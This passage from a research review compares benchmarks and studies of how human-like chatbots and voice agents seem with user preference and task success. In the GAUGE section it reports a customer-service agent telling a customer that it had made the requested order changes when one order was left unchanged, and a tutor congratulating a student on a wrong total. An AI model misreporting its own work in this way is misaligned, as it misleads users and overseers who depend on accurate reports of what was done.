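| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 12% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, fully trained | 100% / 76% | 100% / 92% | 100% / 97% |

The proprietary models' lead over open-weight ones is largest in the long-horizon setting, where there is more character history to keep track of. At the 0.95 threshold, all three proprietary models passed at least 76% of situations, compared with at most 52% for the untrained open-weight models. In everyday chat, however, the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Flash did better than GPT-5.5.

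GPT-5.5's results depend heavily on which style the rubric rewards. The long-horizon rubric has an explicit rule that formality and length are not failures in themselves, and GPT-5.5 passed 96% of situations at 0.85. It passed 64% in everyday chat, where formal connecting words and over-explaining count against a model, and none in game chat. Its everyday chat average also fell from 96.8 in July to 88.2 in September, mostly because of its per-message score. The characters, checkboxes and software changed somewhat between the two versions, and OpenAI may have changed the model behind its service. A difference of a few points between models in one version of the benchmark is therefore weak evidence of which is more human-like in general.

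Game chat was hard mainly because of punctuation. One dimension requires players to avoid joining phrases with commas, colons or dashes, and to put only one point in each message. This dimension has 50 of the 111 points of per-message weight. The strongest models scored at most 0.54 on it. Even if such a model were perfect in every other respect, its per-message score would be

$$\frac{61 + 50 \times 0.54}{111} \approx 0.79$$

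and its overall score would be just under 0.90. Another dimension, with nearly a third of the whole-conversation weight, also rewards short, fragmented messages. Together, the two account for about 38% of the final score.

### What the trained 9B model's result means

The trained 9B model passed every game-chat situation at the 0.85 threshold and 97% at 0.95. The best proprietary model, Gemini, passed 29% at 0.85. Because punctuation has so much weight, the result mainly shows that a small model can learn how players type. That is useful to a game company, and the supervised training for this setting used only 430 examples. But Gemini had received no such training, and an instruction about punctuation might close much of the gap.

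Training and testing used the same rubric in September, as in July. The rubric was used to select examples for supervised fine-tuning and to set rewards for reinforcement learning, so the trained model could be expected to score high on it. Liu and colleagues name Qwen3.5-397B as the test judge but don't name the model that gave the rewards during training, so it isn't clear whether the September model was also trained on rewards from the judge that tested it. The published results use the best checkpoint (saved version of the model) for each setting, so the three columns in the table may come from three different versions of the trained model.

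Two other results suggest that the rubric measures a particular kind of human-likeness. HumanLM and OSIM, which other researchers trained to simulate people, scored 0.61 and 0.30 on everyday chat, lower than the untrained 9B model's 0.64. They may be poor at Chinese messaging or have trouble with the required output format.

The 9B model passed 72% of everyday situations at 0.95 when trained with fixed weights and 76% with adaptive weights, a difference of two situations. In the long-horizon setting, it passed 74% with fixed weights and 92% with adaptive weights. Most of the improvement over the untrained model therefore came from training on the rubric, even with fixed weights, but the adaptive weights seem to have helped with longer conversations.

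To check the judge, Liu and colleagues had human annotators and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score 50 everyday conversations for each of six models.

| Model | Human annotators | Qwen judge | DeepSeek judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (thinking) | 1.000 | 0.978 | 0.983 |
| Gemini-3.5 Flash | 0.956 | 0.978 | 0.979 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.941 | 0.941 | 0.965 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.934 | 0.968 | 0.979 |
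| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 0.882 | 0.914 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 0.626 | 0.641 | 0.739 |

All three put Claude first or joint first, GPT-5.5 fifth and the untrained 9B model last. They disagreed about the models in the middle, whose scores were close. People and LLM judges agreed less in *Who Is Your Ideal Companion?*, where the LLM judges tended to give higher marks and ranked one DeepSeek model higher than people did.

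The check supports the judge's broad ranking in everyday chat. But it didn't include the trained 9B model, so it can't show whether people would agree with that model's score of 0.98. A judge that is reliable on ordinary models can still overrate one that has learned exactly what the rubric rewards. The check also didn't cover game chat, where the trained model's lead was largest.

The annotators also used the same rubric as the LLM judges. Their agreement with the judges shows that the judges apply the criteria much as people do, but not that the criteria capture what makes a chat partner seem human. A better test would be to ask players who had never seen the rubric to compare the trained model's messages with those of real players.

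Using the same models and situations, Liu and colleagues found that annotators judged conversations more human-like when the models could choose when to write than when they had to take strict turns. So a model's score depends partly on the messaging system it runs in.

### Passing the rubric and helping the user

A model can fail AnthroDial by doing what a user needs. Honestly saying it is an AI voids the conversation, and an expert answer to a tax question loses points if the character knows little about tax. A model can also lose points for offering an upset person a solution before comforting them. These criteria are reasonable for judging how well a model plays a character, but they make a low pass rate a poor guide to how useful the model is.

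The rubric also does not measure whether answers are correct, only whether facts stay consistent within the conversation and with the character. The ban on dangerous advice prevents some of the worst errors, but the benchmark does not separately measure whether the user's problem gets solved.

*HeartBench* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2025), another Chinese benchmark with similar aims, treats admitting to being an AI in the opposite way to AnthroDial. It scored 13 models on 296 conversations drawn from counselling and similar situations. The paper praises Claude Sonnet 4.5 for recognising its limitations as an AI, which contributed to a score of 85 for self-awareness. It criticises models that agree to be a user's lifelong partner without asking about the loneliness behind the request. In AnthroDial, a character who accepted such a request might score well if it suited the relationship.

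The open-weight Qwen3-235B had the highest average score on *HeartBench*'s ordinary cases, and Claude had the highest on the hard ones. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also the judge and had helped write the scoring criteria. Psychology experts agreed with 87% of its checkbox decisions on a sample, which supports its individual verdicts but doesn't rule out that the criteria favor its own style. A footnote describes the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 entries as placeholders for expected performance, so their scores shouldn't count as evidence.

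### Earlier comparisons

In 2023, proprietary models had a much clearer lead. *DialogBench* (Ou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested 26 models on 12 multiple-choice tasks about conversations, such as identifying a speaker's emotion or choosing a reply that fits a personality. It defined human-likeness as the ability to do these tasks, so the score was the share of correct answers.

| System | English | Chinese |
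|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 92.5% | 93.3% |
| GPT-4 | 86.1% | 81.5% |
| ChatGPT | 78.1% | 70.4% |
| Baichuan2-13B-Chat, the best open-weight chat model | 68.9% | 66.4% |

GPT-4 had an advantage in this test because it generated the questions and the researchers kept only those it rated as correct. Without that filter, its Chinese score was 77.3%, still well ahead of the other models. However, the open-weight chat models had at most 20 billion parameters, so the gap partly reflects their size.

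Ou and colleagues also found that chat models were worse at recognising emotions than models trained only to predict text, with average English scores of 46% and 57%. They suggest that assistant training taught models to complete tasks at the expense of noticing feelings. That is plausible, but the two groups were also tested differently, which may explain some of the gap. Chat models had to write the letter of an answer, while for the others the researchers took the answer the model gave the highest probability.

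*HLB* (2024) compared how models and people use language in 10 psycholinguistic experiments. The open-weight Llama models scored significantly higher than OpenAI's models. The Mistral models, also open-weight, scored much lower than Llama, and that gap was larger than the one between Llama and OpenAI. GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-3.5, so a more capable model wasn't necessarily more human-like.

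*LLM Roleplay* (Tamoyan, Schuff and Gurevych, 2024) compared models that played the human user. Twenty people each worked through ten tasks in maths, coding and general knowledge with a Llama-2 chatbot. Four models then attempted the same tasks with the same chatbot while playing people of the same age, education and background. Another 20 people saw a real and a simulated conversation side by side and had to pick the simulated one. The table shows how often they picked wrongly, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. It also shows two kinds of fault.

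| Model playing the user | Undetected | Wrote several prompts instead of one | Answered its own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 44% | 8% | 6% |
| GPT-4 | 35% | 39% | 5% |
| Llama-2 | 33.5% | 9% | 6% |
| Vicuna | 22.5% | 6% | 69% |

Mixtral, an open-weight model, went undetected most often, but its lead over the proprietary GPT-4 wasn't statistically significant. Readers detected Vicuna significantly more often than any other model, which is consistent with its tendency to answer its own questions, something real users rarely do. GPT-4 often didn't follow the instruction to write a single prompt, yet it went undetected slightly more often than Llama-2, which followed that instruction much better. The software kept only the first prompt, so readers may never have seen GPT-4's most common fault.

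These fault rates come close to a comparison between human-likeness and a qualification rate, but Tamoyan and colleagues counted formatting and role-playing errors, not whether the conversations achieved their goals. No published study seems to compare several models on both human-likeness and a separate qualification rate for task quality. The Swedish forum study by Norlund and Stenbom is set up for this kind of comparison, but it covers a single model from 2021. That model's typical failures included completely misunderstanding the question and moving to a related but irrelevant topic, and a person might also make either mistake.

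## Whether users prefer the replies that seem more human

Most people say they want more human-like chatbots when researchers ask them, but when they choose between actual replies or voices, the more human-like one has a much smaller advantage and sometimes loses. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. Afterwards, 76.2% said they would prefer an AI more human-like than the one they had just used. However, they weren't choosing between two real chatbots, and they could interpret "more human-like" however they wanted.

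### How HumT scores a text

Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky compared human-like tone with people's choices on a large scale in *HumT DumT*. Their score, HumT, measures whether a text sounds like something a particular person said, using probabilities from GPT-2, an older language model:

$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

Here s is the text, cut to its first 300 characters, and each probability is an average over 100 calculations.

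Suppose the text is "Hello!" and the three probabilities are 3, 3 and 2 in a million. The score is log(6/2), or about 1.10. For a line of computer code, the probabilities might be 1, 1 and 4 in a billion, which gives log(2/4), or about −0.69. A higher score means a more human-like tone. Because the top of the fraction adds two probabilities, the score would be log 2, or about 0.69, if all three sentences were equally probable, so 0 isn't an exact dividing line.

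To check the score, four students read 120 texts and judged whether each seemed to come from a human-like source. They mostly agreed with one another, and the texts they called human-like had higher scores. But the students already knew the project, so they may have shared the researchers' idea of a human-like tone.

### Preferred replies have a slightly less human-like tone

Cheng and colleagues scored more than 400,000 examples from five datasets that record which of two replies to the same prompt was judged better. Two of the datasets, one from Chatbot Arena and one called PRISM, contain choices by people using chatbots. PRISM covers about 1,500 people in 75 countries. Developers use the other three datasets to train models. In all five, the preferred replies had a lower average HumT score.

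The differences were small. The largest was in PRISM, where the rejected replies averaged about 0.08 and the preferred ones about 0.04. Because HumT is a logarithm, this makes the preferred replies about 4% less human-like (e^0.04 ≈ 1.04). The difference is statistically significant because there are so many examples, but it would not reliably predict which of two replies a particular user will choose.

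The result was fairly consistent across topics. In the Chatbot Arena data, the preferred replies scored lower on every topic, although the difference for maths questions could be due to chance. The exception was greetings in PRISM, where the preferred replies scored 3% higher, which could also be due to chance. Users' gender, race, age and experience with language models made no significant difference.

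If the preferred reply scores lower on human-likeness, that doesn't prove the user chose it for its tone. When one user asked a chatbot how old it was, one model answered that it was 30 and another that it was an AI without a physical form. The user preferred the second answer, which had a less human-like tone but was also true. Many of the comparisons were between models of different ability, and a better model may use fewer pleasantries.

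### Training a model to sound less human

An experiment can separate tone from ability better, because both versions come from the same model. Cheng and colleagues' training method, DumT, applies direct preference optimisation to 500 pairs of replies in which the preferred reply also had the lower HumT score. They used it on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and trained a control version on 500 pairs chosen at random, regardless of HumT. The DumT version had a significantly less human-like tone than both the original and the control.

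The researchers then ran all three versions on RewardBench, which tests whether a model rates the better of two answers higher. The table shows the share of correct choices overall and in four parts of the benchmark.

| Test | Original | Control | DumT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65% | 68% | 70% |
| Maths reasoning | 54% | 91% | 81% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 72% | 88% | 96% |
| Answering requests that deserve an answer | 74% | 74% | 49% |
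| Easy chat comparisons | 91% | 22% | 12% |

The overall score rose, so by this measure the less human-like tone didn't reduce performance. But the component scores moved in very different directions. The score on easy chat comparisons fell, though the control also did badly on them, so most of that fall probably came from the preference training and not from the change in tone. Only with DumT did the score on requests that deserve an answer fall from 74% to 49%.

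Cheng and colleagues point out that style can affect RewardBench scores. In the maths part, the word "I" appears in 94% of the wrong answers and almost none of the correct ones. A model that has learned to avoid "I" can therefore score higher without being better at maths. In the chat part, the answers that count as correct are more human-like, and one of them opens with "Sure, I can help with that!" The benchmark also tests how a model rates existing answers, which is weak evidence of how well it writes its own.

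The user comparison was less decisive than the 400,000 examples. Cheng and colleagues recruited 492 people in the United States and chose 500 prompts for which DumT's reply was clearly less human-like than the original model's. Three people judged each pair of replies. The majority preferred DumT's reply for 40% of prompts and the original model's for 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So people didn't mind losing the human-like tone, but the experiment doesn't show that they preferred replies without it.

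Among the participants who explained their choices, those who preferred DumT often found its replies less wordy and more to the point, or thought they gave more information. Others objected when the original model expressed feelings that a model can't have. When asked how to tell a five-year-old about a death in the family, it began by saying how sorry it was. "I really don't like the AI implying that it's sorry," one participant wrote. But other people liked the original model for being friendly, casual or engaging.

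The researchers also tried instructing a model to sound less human. People disliked the results, which often seemed "mechanical" or "robotic". Readers seem to object to padding and false claims of feeling more than to natural wording.

### Voices that sound human and voices people want to talk to

Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Likeness and Conversational Preference Diverge for Synthesized Agent Speech in Customer-Service Calls*, removed the difference in content. They took 120 short turns that actors had improvised as customer-service representatives and had six commercial text-to-speech systems speak the same words. Each system used eight voices. The researchers made all the recordings sound like phone calls and played the customer's previous turn first, so that listeners knew what the agent was responding to.

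Listeners then heard two agents speak the same turn. One group answered the question "Which agent sounds more like a real person?" and the other answered "Which agent would you prefer to talk to?" Neither group knew which agents were human. Each listener answered only one of the questions, so nobody could adjust one answer to match the other.

In the first experiment, 455 listeners compared the systems with one another. For each of the four systems whose position changed most, the table shows the estimated chance that a listener would choose it over an average system.

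| System | Sounds more like a real person | Preferred to talk to |
|---|---|---|
| Rime | 68% | 49% |
| Deepgram | 55% | 40% |
| ElevenLabs | 51% | 61% |
| Google | 33% | 49% |

Rime sounded much more human than Google, but listeners were equally willing to talk to either. The change for ElevenLabs could be due to chance. Human-likeness still had some relevance, since OpenAI's system came last on both questions and Cartesia's came first on preference and almost first on human-likeness.

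In the second experiment, 199 other listeners compared each system with the actor's original recording. They judged the system more human-like in 19% of trials but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred Cartesia's system 49% of the time, about as often as they preferred the actors, although it sounded clearly less human.

Part of the rise from 19% to 36% could come from differences in taste. If listeners disagree more about whom they would like to talk to than about who sounds human, their choices will move towards 50%. Girard and colleagues tested this explanation in the first experiment and found that it couldn't account for the differences between the systems. The study shows that a voice can be appealing without passing for human, but listeners still preferred the human in nearly two-thirds of trials in the second experiment, so it isn't evidence that people prefer artificial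 voices.

Differences in delivery explain some of the gap. Listeners thought agents sounded more human, and were more willing to talk to them, when they spoke faster and paused less often between clauses. More variation in pitch also made listeners more willing to talk to an agent but had no clear effect on how human it sounded. Girard and colleagues suggest that a bored or curt representative could sound more human than an enthusiastic one and still be less pleasant for a customer to talk to.

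The researchers also tested three automatic scores that developers use to estimate how natural speech sounds. None of them reliably predicted whom listeners wanted to talk to. When listeners chose the more human of two clips, they were less likely to pick the one with the higher UTMOS or UTMOSv2 score, and NISQA scores showed no association with their choices. All three scores ranked the actors below every synthetic system, although listeners found the actors the most human. A company that chose its voice by these scores could pick one that customers find less human and are no more likely to prefer.

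Differences between the voices of one system were about three-quarters as large as the differences between systems, so testing only one voice per system could produce a misleading ranking. Because human actors supplied all the words, the study can't show how customers would react to a language model's own replies or whether a preferred voice helps solve their problem.

### Different things under one name

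HumT scores "Happy to help!" as very human-like. AnthroDial, the Chinese messaging benchmark, would probably score the same phrase lower because it sounds like an assistant. Removing such phrases could therefore lower a chatbot's human-likeness score on HumT but raise it on AnthroDial.

HumT mostly detects a warm, personal tone. In the replies Cheng and colleagues scored, it correlated at 0.87 with a similar measure of social closeness and at −0.80 with a measure of the speaker's apparent status. *Implicit Humanization in Everyday LLM Moral Judgments* (2026), which uses the same method, cautions that it may miss people who are rude or cold. A grumpy but convincing character could get a low HumT score. The preference for lower HumT is therefore better evidence that users prefer less chatty replies than that they prefer replies that seem less human in every way.

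Ordinary users tend to judge human-likeness by how a chatbot converses. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked participants what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% mentioned how well the conversation flowed, 24% its understanding of their point of view, and 22.5% its response speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness or warmth. A person could want a chatbot to be more human-like in the first three ways and still dislike being told that it is "happy to help".

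### Information, service and companionship

People seem to benefit least from a human manner when they want information. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a version of Llama-3.1-70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it seek or avoid a personal relationship. The relationship-seeking versions joked, simulated emotions, talked about themselves and claimed life experiences they hadn't had. Some participants discussed personal matters and others British politics.

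On scales from 0 to 100, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 7.4 points more engaging and 5.4 points more likeable than the versions that avoided a relationship. Helpfulness ratings differed by only 0.2 points, which could be chance. People also preferred moderate relationship-seeking to the strongest version.

Being more engaging is an advantage for companionship, but the relationship-seeking versions' lead in engagement fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. A company that asks users after a single conversation would therefore overestimate how much they will like this behaviour a month later. Participants who used these versions also felt sadder when conversations ended and became more interested in AI companionship, with no measurable improvement in their emotional or social health.

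*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (2026) seems to conflict with the result for helpfulness. In more than 2,000 interactions with 115 participants, warmth raised ratings of usefulness as well as human-likeness, trust and closeness. Warmth may create a good overall impression that raises every rating, especially in a short test. Warmth was also only one of the things Kirk and colleagues changed, and invented life experiences may have cancelled some of its benefit.

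In customer service, people may respond better to a more human voice even if they never say they prefer it. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which a voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers on a Chinese truck-sharing platform to offer them loads. Adding interjections and filler words raised the chance of a response by 5.6%, the length of the conversation by 24.9% and the chance that a driver intended to accept the order by 10.1%. This evidence comes from real work, but the outcomes measured are the platform's goals, and a longer call isn't necessarily better for a driver.

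The more human option can do worse when something has gone wrong. *Human-like AI not always the answer in customer service* (Septianto, 2026) describes research in which some customers reacted better to a text chatbot than to a voicebot after a service failure. They reported more relief, perhaps because typing is slower and gave them time to calm down. In separate research, customers were more satisfied with a robot that said it understood they felt "angry" than with one that said they felt "bad". Both robots claimed to understand, as a human might, but only the first identified the emotion correctly.

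Whether users prefer human-like replies may also depend on their culture. In a second experiment, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues tested more and less human-like versions of GPT-4o on 2,400 people in six countries. The most human-like version had a name, an informal tone, varied response times and a warmer manner. People wrote more to it but didn't trust it with more money in a game or find it more competent. In Brazil, the human-like features made people more willing to use the chatbot again, while in Japan one of the human-like versions made them less willing. These national findings are tentative because only about 100 people tested each version in each country.

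### When people know they are talking to a machine

In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when people believe a chatbot is a person. Participants exchanged written answers with a partner in a procedure that helps strangers become close quickly. They then rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, where more overlap meant greater closeness. The partner's answers came either from real people or from fictional students invented in February 2024 by PaLM 2, a Google model.

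In the first study, all 322 participants believed that their partner was human. When asked personal questions, such as one about a treasured memory, they felt closer to the AI's characters than to the real people, with average closeness ratings of 4.48 and 3.85. With small talk, the real people scored higher, at 4.33 to 3.82, but that difference could be due to chance.

The AI's answers to the personal questions contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, and participants felt closer to partners who used more of these words. Real people may hold back with a stranger to protect their privacy, which a model has no need to do. But there were only six sets of AI answers and six sets of human ones, so they may also have differed in other ways. The researchers had collected all the answers in advance, so the result doesn't reflect any skill at responding to the participant.

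In the second study, participants who believed they were talking to an AI felt less close to their partner than those who believed the partner was human, with average scores of 3.72 and 4.17. This was true whether the answers came from people or from PaLM 2. Those who believed they were talking to an AI also wrote shorter answers, which suggests they put less effort into the exchange.

According to the paper's full title, AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that the AI and the real people both scored about 3.7 when participants thought they were talking to an AI, so the AI's advantage did disappear. But the label's effect on that advantage wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155). The paper has stronger evidence that an AI label reduces closeness in general than that it removes the AI's advantage.

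A personal remark can have the opposite effect depending on whether readers think a human or a machine wrote it. PaLM 2's characters described invented memories, which may have helped participants feel close to someone they thought was real. The people who compared DumT with the original model knew that both replies came from a machine, and some disliked even an expression of sympathy. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), people found a response presented as human less empathic if they suspected that AI had helped to write it. This happened mainly with responses that emphasised shared feelings and care.

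The AI label seems to lower ratings less when the content is practical. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026), 641 people rated advice for a friend who might be facing a breakup. GPT-4's advice averaged 4.02 out of 5 for quality, and human advice averaged 3.58. Labelling the advice as AI-written lowered the ratings slightly, but not by enough to meet the study's threshold for significance. Participants rated GPT-4's advice higher even though other readers had previously judged its texts to be less human than the human-written ones (4.40 compared with 4.87 out of 5).

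Some benefits of a human manner remain when a chatbot discloses what it is. Telling the truck drivers at the start that the caller was a chatbot reduced responses by about 11%, but filler words still improved the results of those calls. Girard and colleagues didn't tell their listeners which voices were synthetic, so Cartesia's 49% might be lower with customers who know they are talking to a machine.

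Some people prefer to talk to an AI because it isn't a person. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. Between 63% and 76% chose the AI, depending on the study, and those who did expected it to be much less judgmental. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, people more often chose a human, perhaps because they would receive only one reply and had less reason to fear a stranger's judgment.

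Shi and colleagues then randomly assigned people to five minutes of text chat with an AI or a human, regardless of which they had chosen, and told them which it was. Among those who had wanted an AI, people who got one rated the conversation higher than people who talked to a human. Among those who had wanted a human, the AI was not rated higher on empathy or enjoyment. An LLM judge rated the AI's replies equally empathic in both groups, so the difference probably came from what people wanted rather than how human the replies seemed.

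## Task success in conversations that people find human or satisfying

To test whether a good impression predicts success, researchers must measure success separately from how the conversation felt. No published study seems to have had people rate a set of conversations for human-likeness and then checked separately whether each one achieved its goal. The nearest evidence comes from studies of customer satisfaction, voice agents and sales.

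### Satisfying conversations that had failed

*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) compared satisfaction with success on the retail and airline tasks of τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated customer might want to change an order or rebook a flight. The benchmark checks the final state of the records. In some retail tasks, a language model also checks what the agent said, but this changed the result in only 4.5% of the conversations where it applied.

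Three people rated 150 of these conversations from 1 to 7 without knowing the outcome or which version of the agent they were reading. They saw only what a customer would see and were told to rate "the feeling of being served, not the mechanics". The researchers counted the panel as satisfied if its average rating was 5 or more. This was true of 40 conversations, 23 of which (57.5%) had failed.

That figure needs to be compared with the failure rate for the whole sample, which was almost the same.

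| Panel's view | Succeeded | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 17 | 23 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 47 | 63 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 64 | 86 | 57.3% |

In this sample, the panel's satisfaction didn't help predict whether a task had succeeded or failed. The paper's significance tests compare the 57.5% failure rate among satisfying conversations with a ceiling of 20%. They show that satisfying conversations failed often, but not that they failed more often than others.

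Only 40 conversations were satisfying, so their true failure rate could be anywhere from about 41% to 73%, and satisfaction might still be slightly informative about success. But a strong positive relationship is unlikely, because the correlation between satisfaction and success across all 150 conversations was slightly negative (−0.147). The panel's ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return predicted success no better. Of the conversations that the panel rated as helpful, 63% had failed.

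One customer asked for all their pending T-shirt orders to be changed to a small purple polyester V-neck. The agent replied that it had made both changes, and the panel gave the conversation 5.5. But the agent had carried out only 12 of the 13 necessary actions and left one order unchanged. A reader could not have learned this from the agent's messages, although the customer would find out when the parcel arrived.

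The sample was also unusual because the panel rated 12 versions of one model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the researchers had deliberately impaired four of them, for example by cutting off long replies. One impaired version had to stop after six steps and completed none of its tasks, yet its average satisfaction score of 4.64 was the second highest of the 12. Each step seemed helpful, and readers had no final result to judge. Such failures may weaken the link between satisfaction and success more than a working system's ordinary mistakes would.

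The second data set contains maths tutoring conversations from SimulatorArena. Students rated 31 conversations at least 8 out of 10, and 12 of those (38.7%) ended with a wrong answer. In one that the student rated 10, the problem was to find how many passes 11 players make if each passes to every other player three times. The tutor correctly worked out that one player makes 30 passes, but then congratulated the student on a total of 165 instead of 330.

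Bodhwani and colleagues don't give the failure rate for all 50 graded tutoring conversations. It could be anywhere from 24%, if none of the other 19 failed, to 62%, if all of them did. The 38.7% figure therefore shows that people can be very satisfied with a wrong answer, but not whether satisfaction predicted correctness.

A judge's approval is a much better sign of success when the judge has information about the outcome. In a larger set of about 3,700 conversations with 25 agents, 40.2% failed. When Claude Opus 4.8 played a shopper who saw only the spoken messages, 32.7% of the conversations it was satisfied with had failed. That fell to 20% when the model could also see the customer's goal and the agent's actions, and was told to check whether the agent followed policy and solved the problem. Because the second set of instructions also asked a different question, the improvement may not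 come entirely from the extra information.

### How far the result applies to human-likeness

*GAUGE* measures satisfaction. The panel was not asked whether the agent seemed human, so the 57.5% can't be read as the failure rate of human-like conversations.

There are some reasons to expect a similar result for human-likeness. A person judging it would see the same messages as the panel and have even less reason to think about the outcome. The panel's five ratings also rose and fell together, so they may mostly reflect one general impression. Human-likeness may be part of that impression, since raters of BlenderBot gave similar answers when asked which reply was more human and which they preferred.

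But human-likeness and preference can also diverge, as they did for the customer-service voices, so human-likeness could have its own relationship with task success, in either direction. A casual agent might skip a necessary confirmation, for instance, or get more information from a customer who feels at ease. *GAUGE* is a good reason to check outcomes separately, but it doesn't show how human-likeness would relate to them.

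### Models can agree when conversations don't

A human-likeness score could rank models in the right order and still be poor at predicting which individual conversations succeed. Suppose three models hold 100 conversations each. Model A seems human in 40 and succeeds in 40, model B seems human in 60 and succeeds in 60, and model C seems human in 80 and succeeds in 80. Human-likeness and success are perfectly correlated across the models.

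Suppose that within each model, human-like conversations succeed at the same rate as the others. At a 40% success rate, model A would succeed in 16 of its 40 human-like conversations and 24 of the other 60. The table gives the counts for models A, B and C, in that order, and their totals.

| | Successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | 16 + 36 + 64 = 116 | 24 + 24 + 16 = 64 |
| Not human-like | 24 + 24 + 16 = 64 | 36 + 16 + 4 = 56 |

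In 128 of the 300 conversations (43%), the model either seemed human but failed the task, or succeeded without seeming human. A company that picked the most human-like model would still get the most successful one. But if it reviewed only the conversations that didn't seem human, it would miss 64 of the 120 failures.

*GAUGE* shows a similar pattern for satisfaction. Across its 25 agents, the published averages give a rank correlation of about 0.84 between the simulated shopper's satisfaction and the success rate, so more successful agents generally satisfied the shopper more. But the satisfaction scores were no better than chance at distinguishing individual successful conversations from failed ones. A successful conversation would score higher than a failed one about 49% of the time, counting ties as half.

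The correlation across agents also depends on including very weak ones. One version of Qwen3-32B averaged 5.60 out of 7 for satisfaction but succeeded in 37% of its conversations, while GPT-5.4 averaged 5.56 and succeeded in 77%. Even the judge with access to the agent's actions was less reliable in close comparisons, which developers often have to make. Its ranking of all 25 agents correlated at 0.94 with success, but when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, it ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time.

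Satisfaction can also depend on the customer. The researchers instructed the simulated customers to behave in six ways, including cooperatively, impatiently and anxiously. Agents succeeded equally often with anxious and sceptical customers, but satisfaction differed between the two groups by 1.2 points out of 7. An agent could therefore get a better rating by serving customers who are easier to satisfy, without solving more problems.

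### Voice agents that sound good and voice agents that finish

*DuplexWorld* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026), a study of voice agents, comes closer to comparing human-likeness with task success. It tested five speech-to-speech systems on 144 tasks, including banking and insurance calls and guiding a pedestrian through an unfamiliar city. Simulated users held 3,825 spoken conversations with the systems. To score task success, a program checked the final records or whether the pedestrian was at the destination. Other measures covered conversational flow and sound quality.

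The systems that were best at conversation weren't the best at completing tasks, and sound quality didn't predict success. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the highest success rate at 49%, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 43%. Grok reached the correct final state in 78% of conversations, but full success could also require the right actions, the right statements or an efficient route. How often a system did less work than the task needed predicted success much better, with a correlation of −0.85.

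The evidence on human-likeness is limited because automatic programs scored the sound quality. Two of them, UTMOS and NISQA, poorly predicted how human a voice sounded in the customer-service study. Five systems are also too few to rule out a relationship. Bhosale and colleagues show that an agent can score well on a measure of conversation by doing nothing. A silent agent would score almost perfectly on ignoring background distractions, so the researchers interpret such scores alongside the amount of work done.

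*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) also scored accuracy and experience separately. To pass on accuracy, an agent had to leave the database in exactly the right state, stay faithful to its instructions and say details such as confirmation codes correctly. To pass on experience, it had to be concise, keep the conversation moving and speak at the right time. None of the 12 systems passed more than half of its conversations on accuracy and also more than half on experience. A better system could improve on both, so this result doesn't mean that the two conflict. None of the experience measures assessed whether the agent seemed human.

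### Selling to real and scripted customers

Sales seems a good test because researchers can count how many people buy, but not all sales studies do this. In *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales*, Kaewtawee, Modecrua and colleagues (2025) built a Thai-speaking agent that imitated a company's best telephone salespeople. They sampled about 1,000 calls, studied the best ones, and turned what they learned into instructions for a Gemini voice model.

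An actor then played the same three customers in calls with the AI and with human agents. Seven evaluators scored the recordings on 22 criteria without knowing which agents were human. The AI did about as well as people at introducing itself and explaining the product, but worse at steering the call towards a sale, handling objections and closing, especially with difficult customers. Someone who heard only the start of a call could easily have overestimated the AI.

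Part of the problem was the instructions' heavy emphasis on politeness, which led the agent to let customers ramble too often instead of bringing them back to the subject. The researchers softened that emphasis, stated the goal more clearly and gave the model a little extra training. Its scores for objection handling and sales drive then rose by roughly 20%. But the scores came from evaluators and the customer was an actor, so the study can't show whether the changes would have led to more sales.

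*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a randomised trial with real purchases. Tannenbaum is the founder and chief executive of the company that operates Javo, the sales agent tested, and does not claim that the study was registered or that its statistics were independently reviewed. Between May and September 2026, the trial assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to versions of the sites with no sales agent, with Javo, or with GPT-5.2 in the same chat window with the same tools. On 20 of the sites, some visitors could chat with the company's own staff.

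Javo is an open-weight Qwen model further trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Visitors who wrote to Javo were 21.6% more likely to order, book or become a qualified sales lead than those who wrote to GPT-5.2, a relative increase that would raise a 10% rate to about 12.2%. Javo and human staff had nearly equal rates, at 11.26% and 11.20%, and nearly equal customer satisfaction scores, at 4.42 and 4.43 out of 5.

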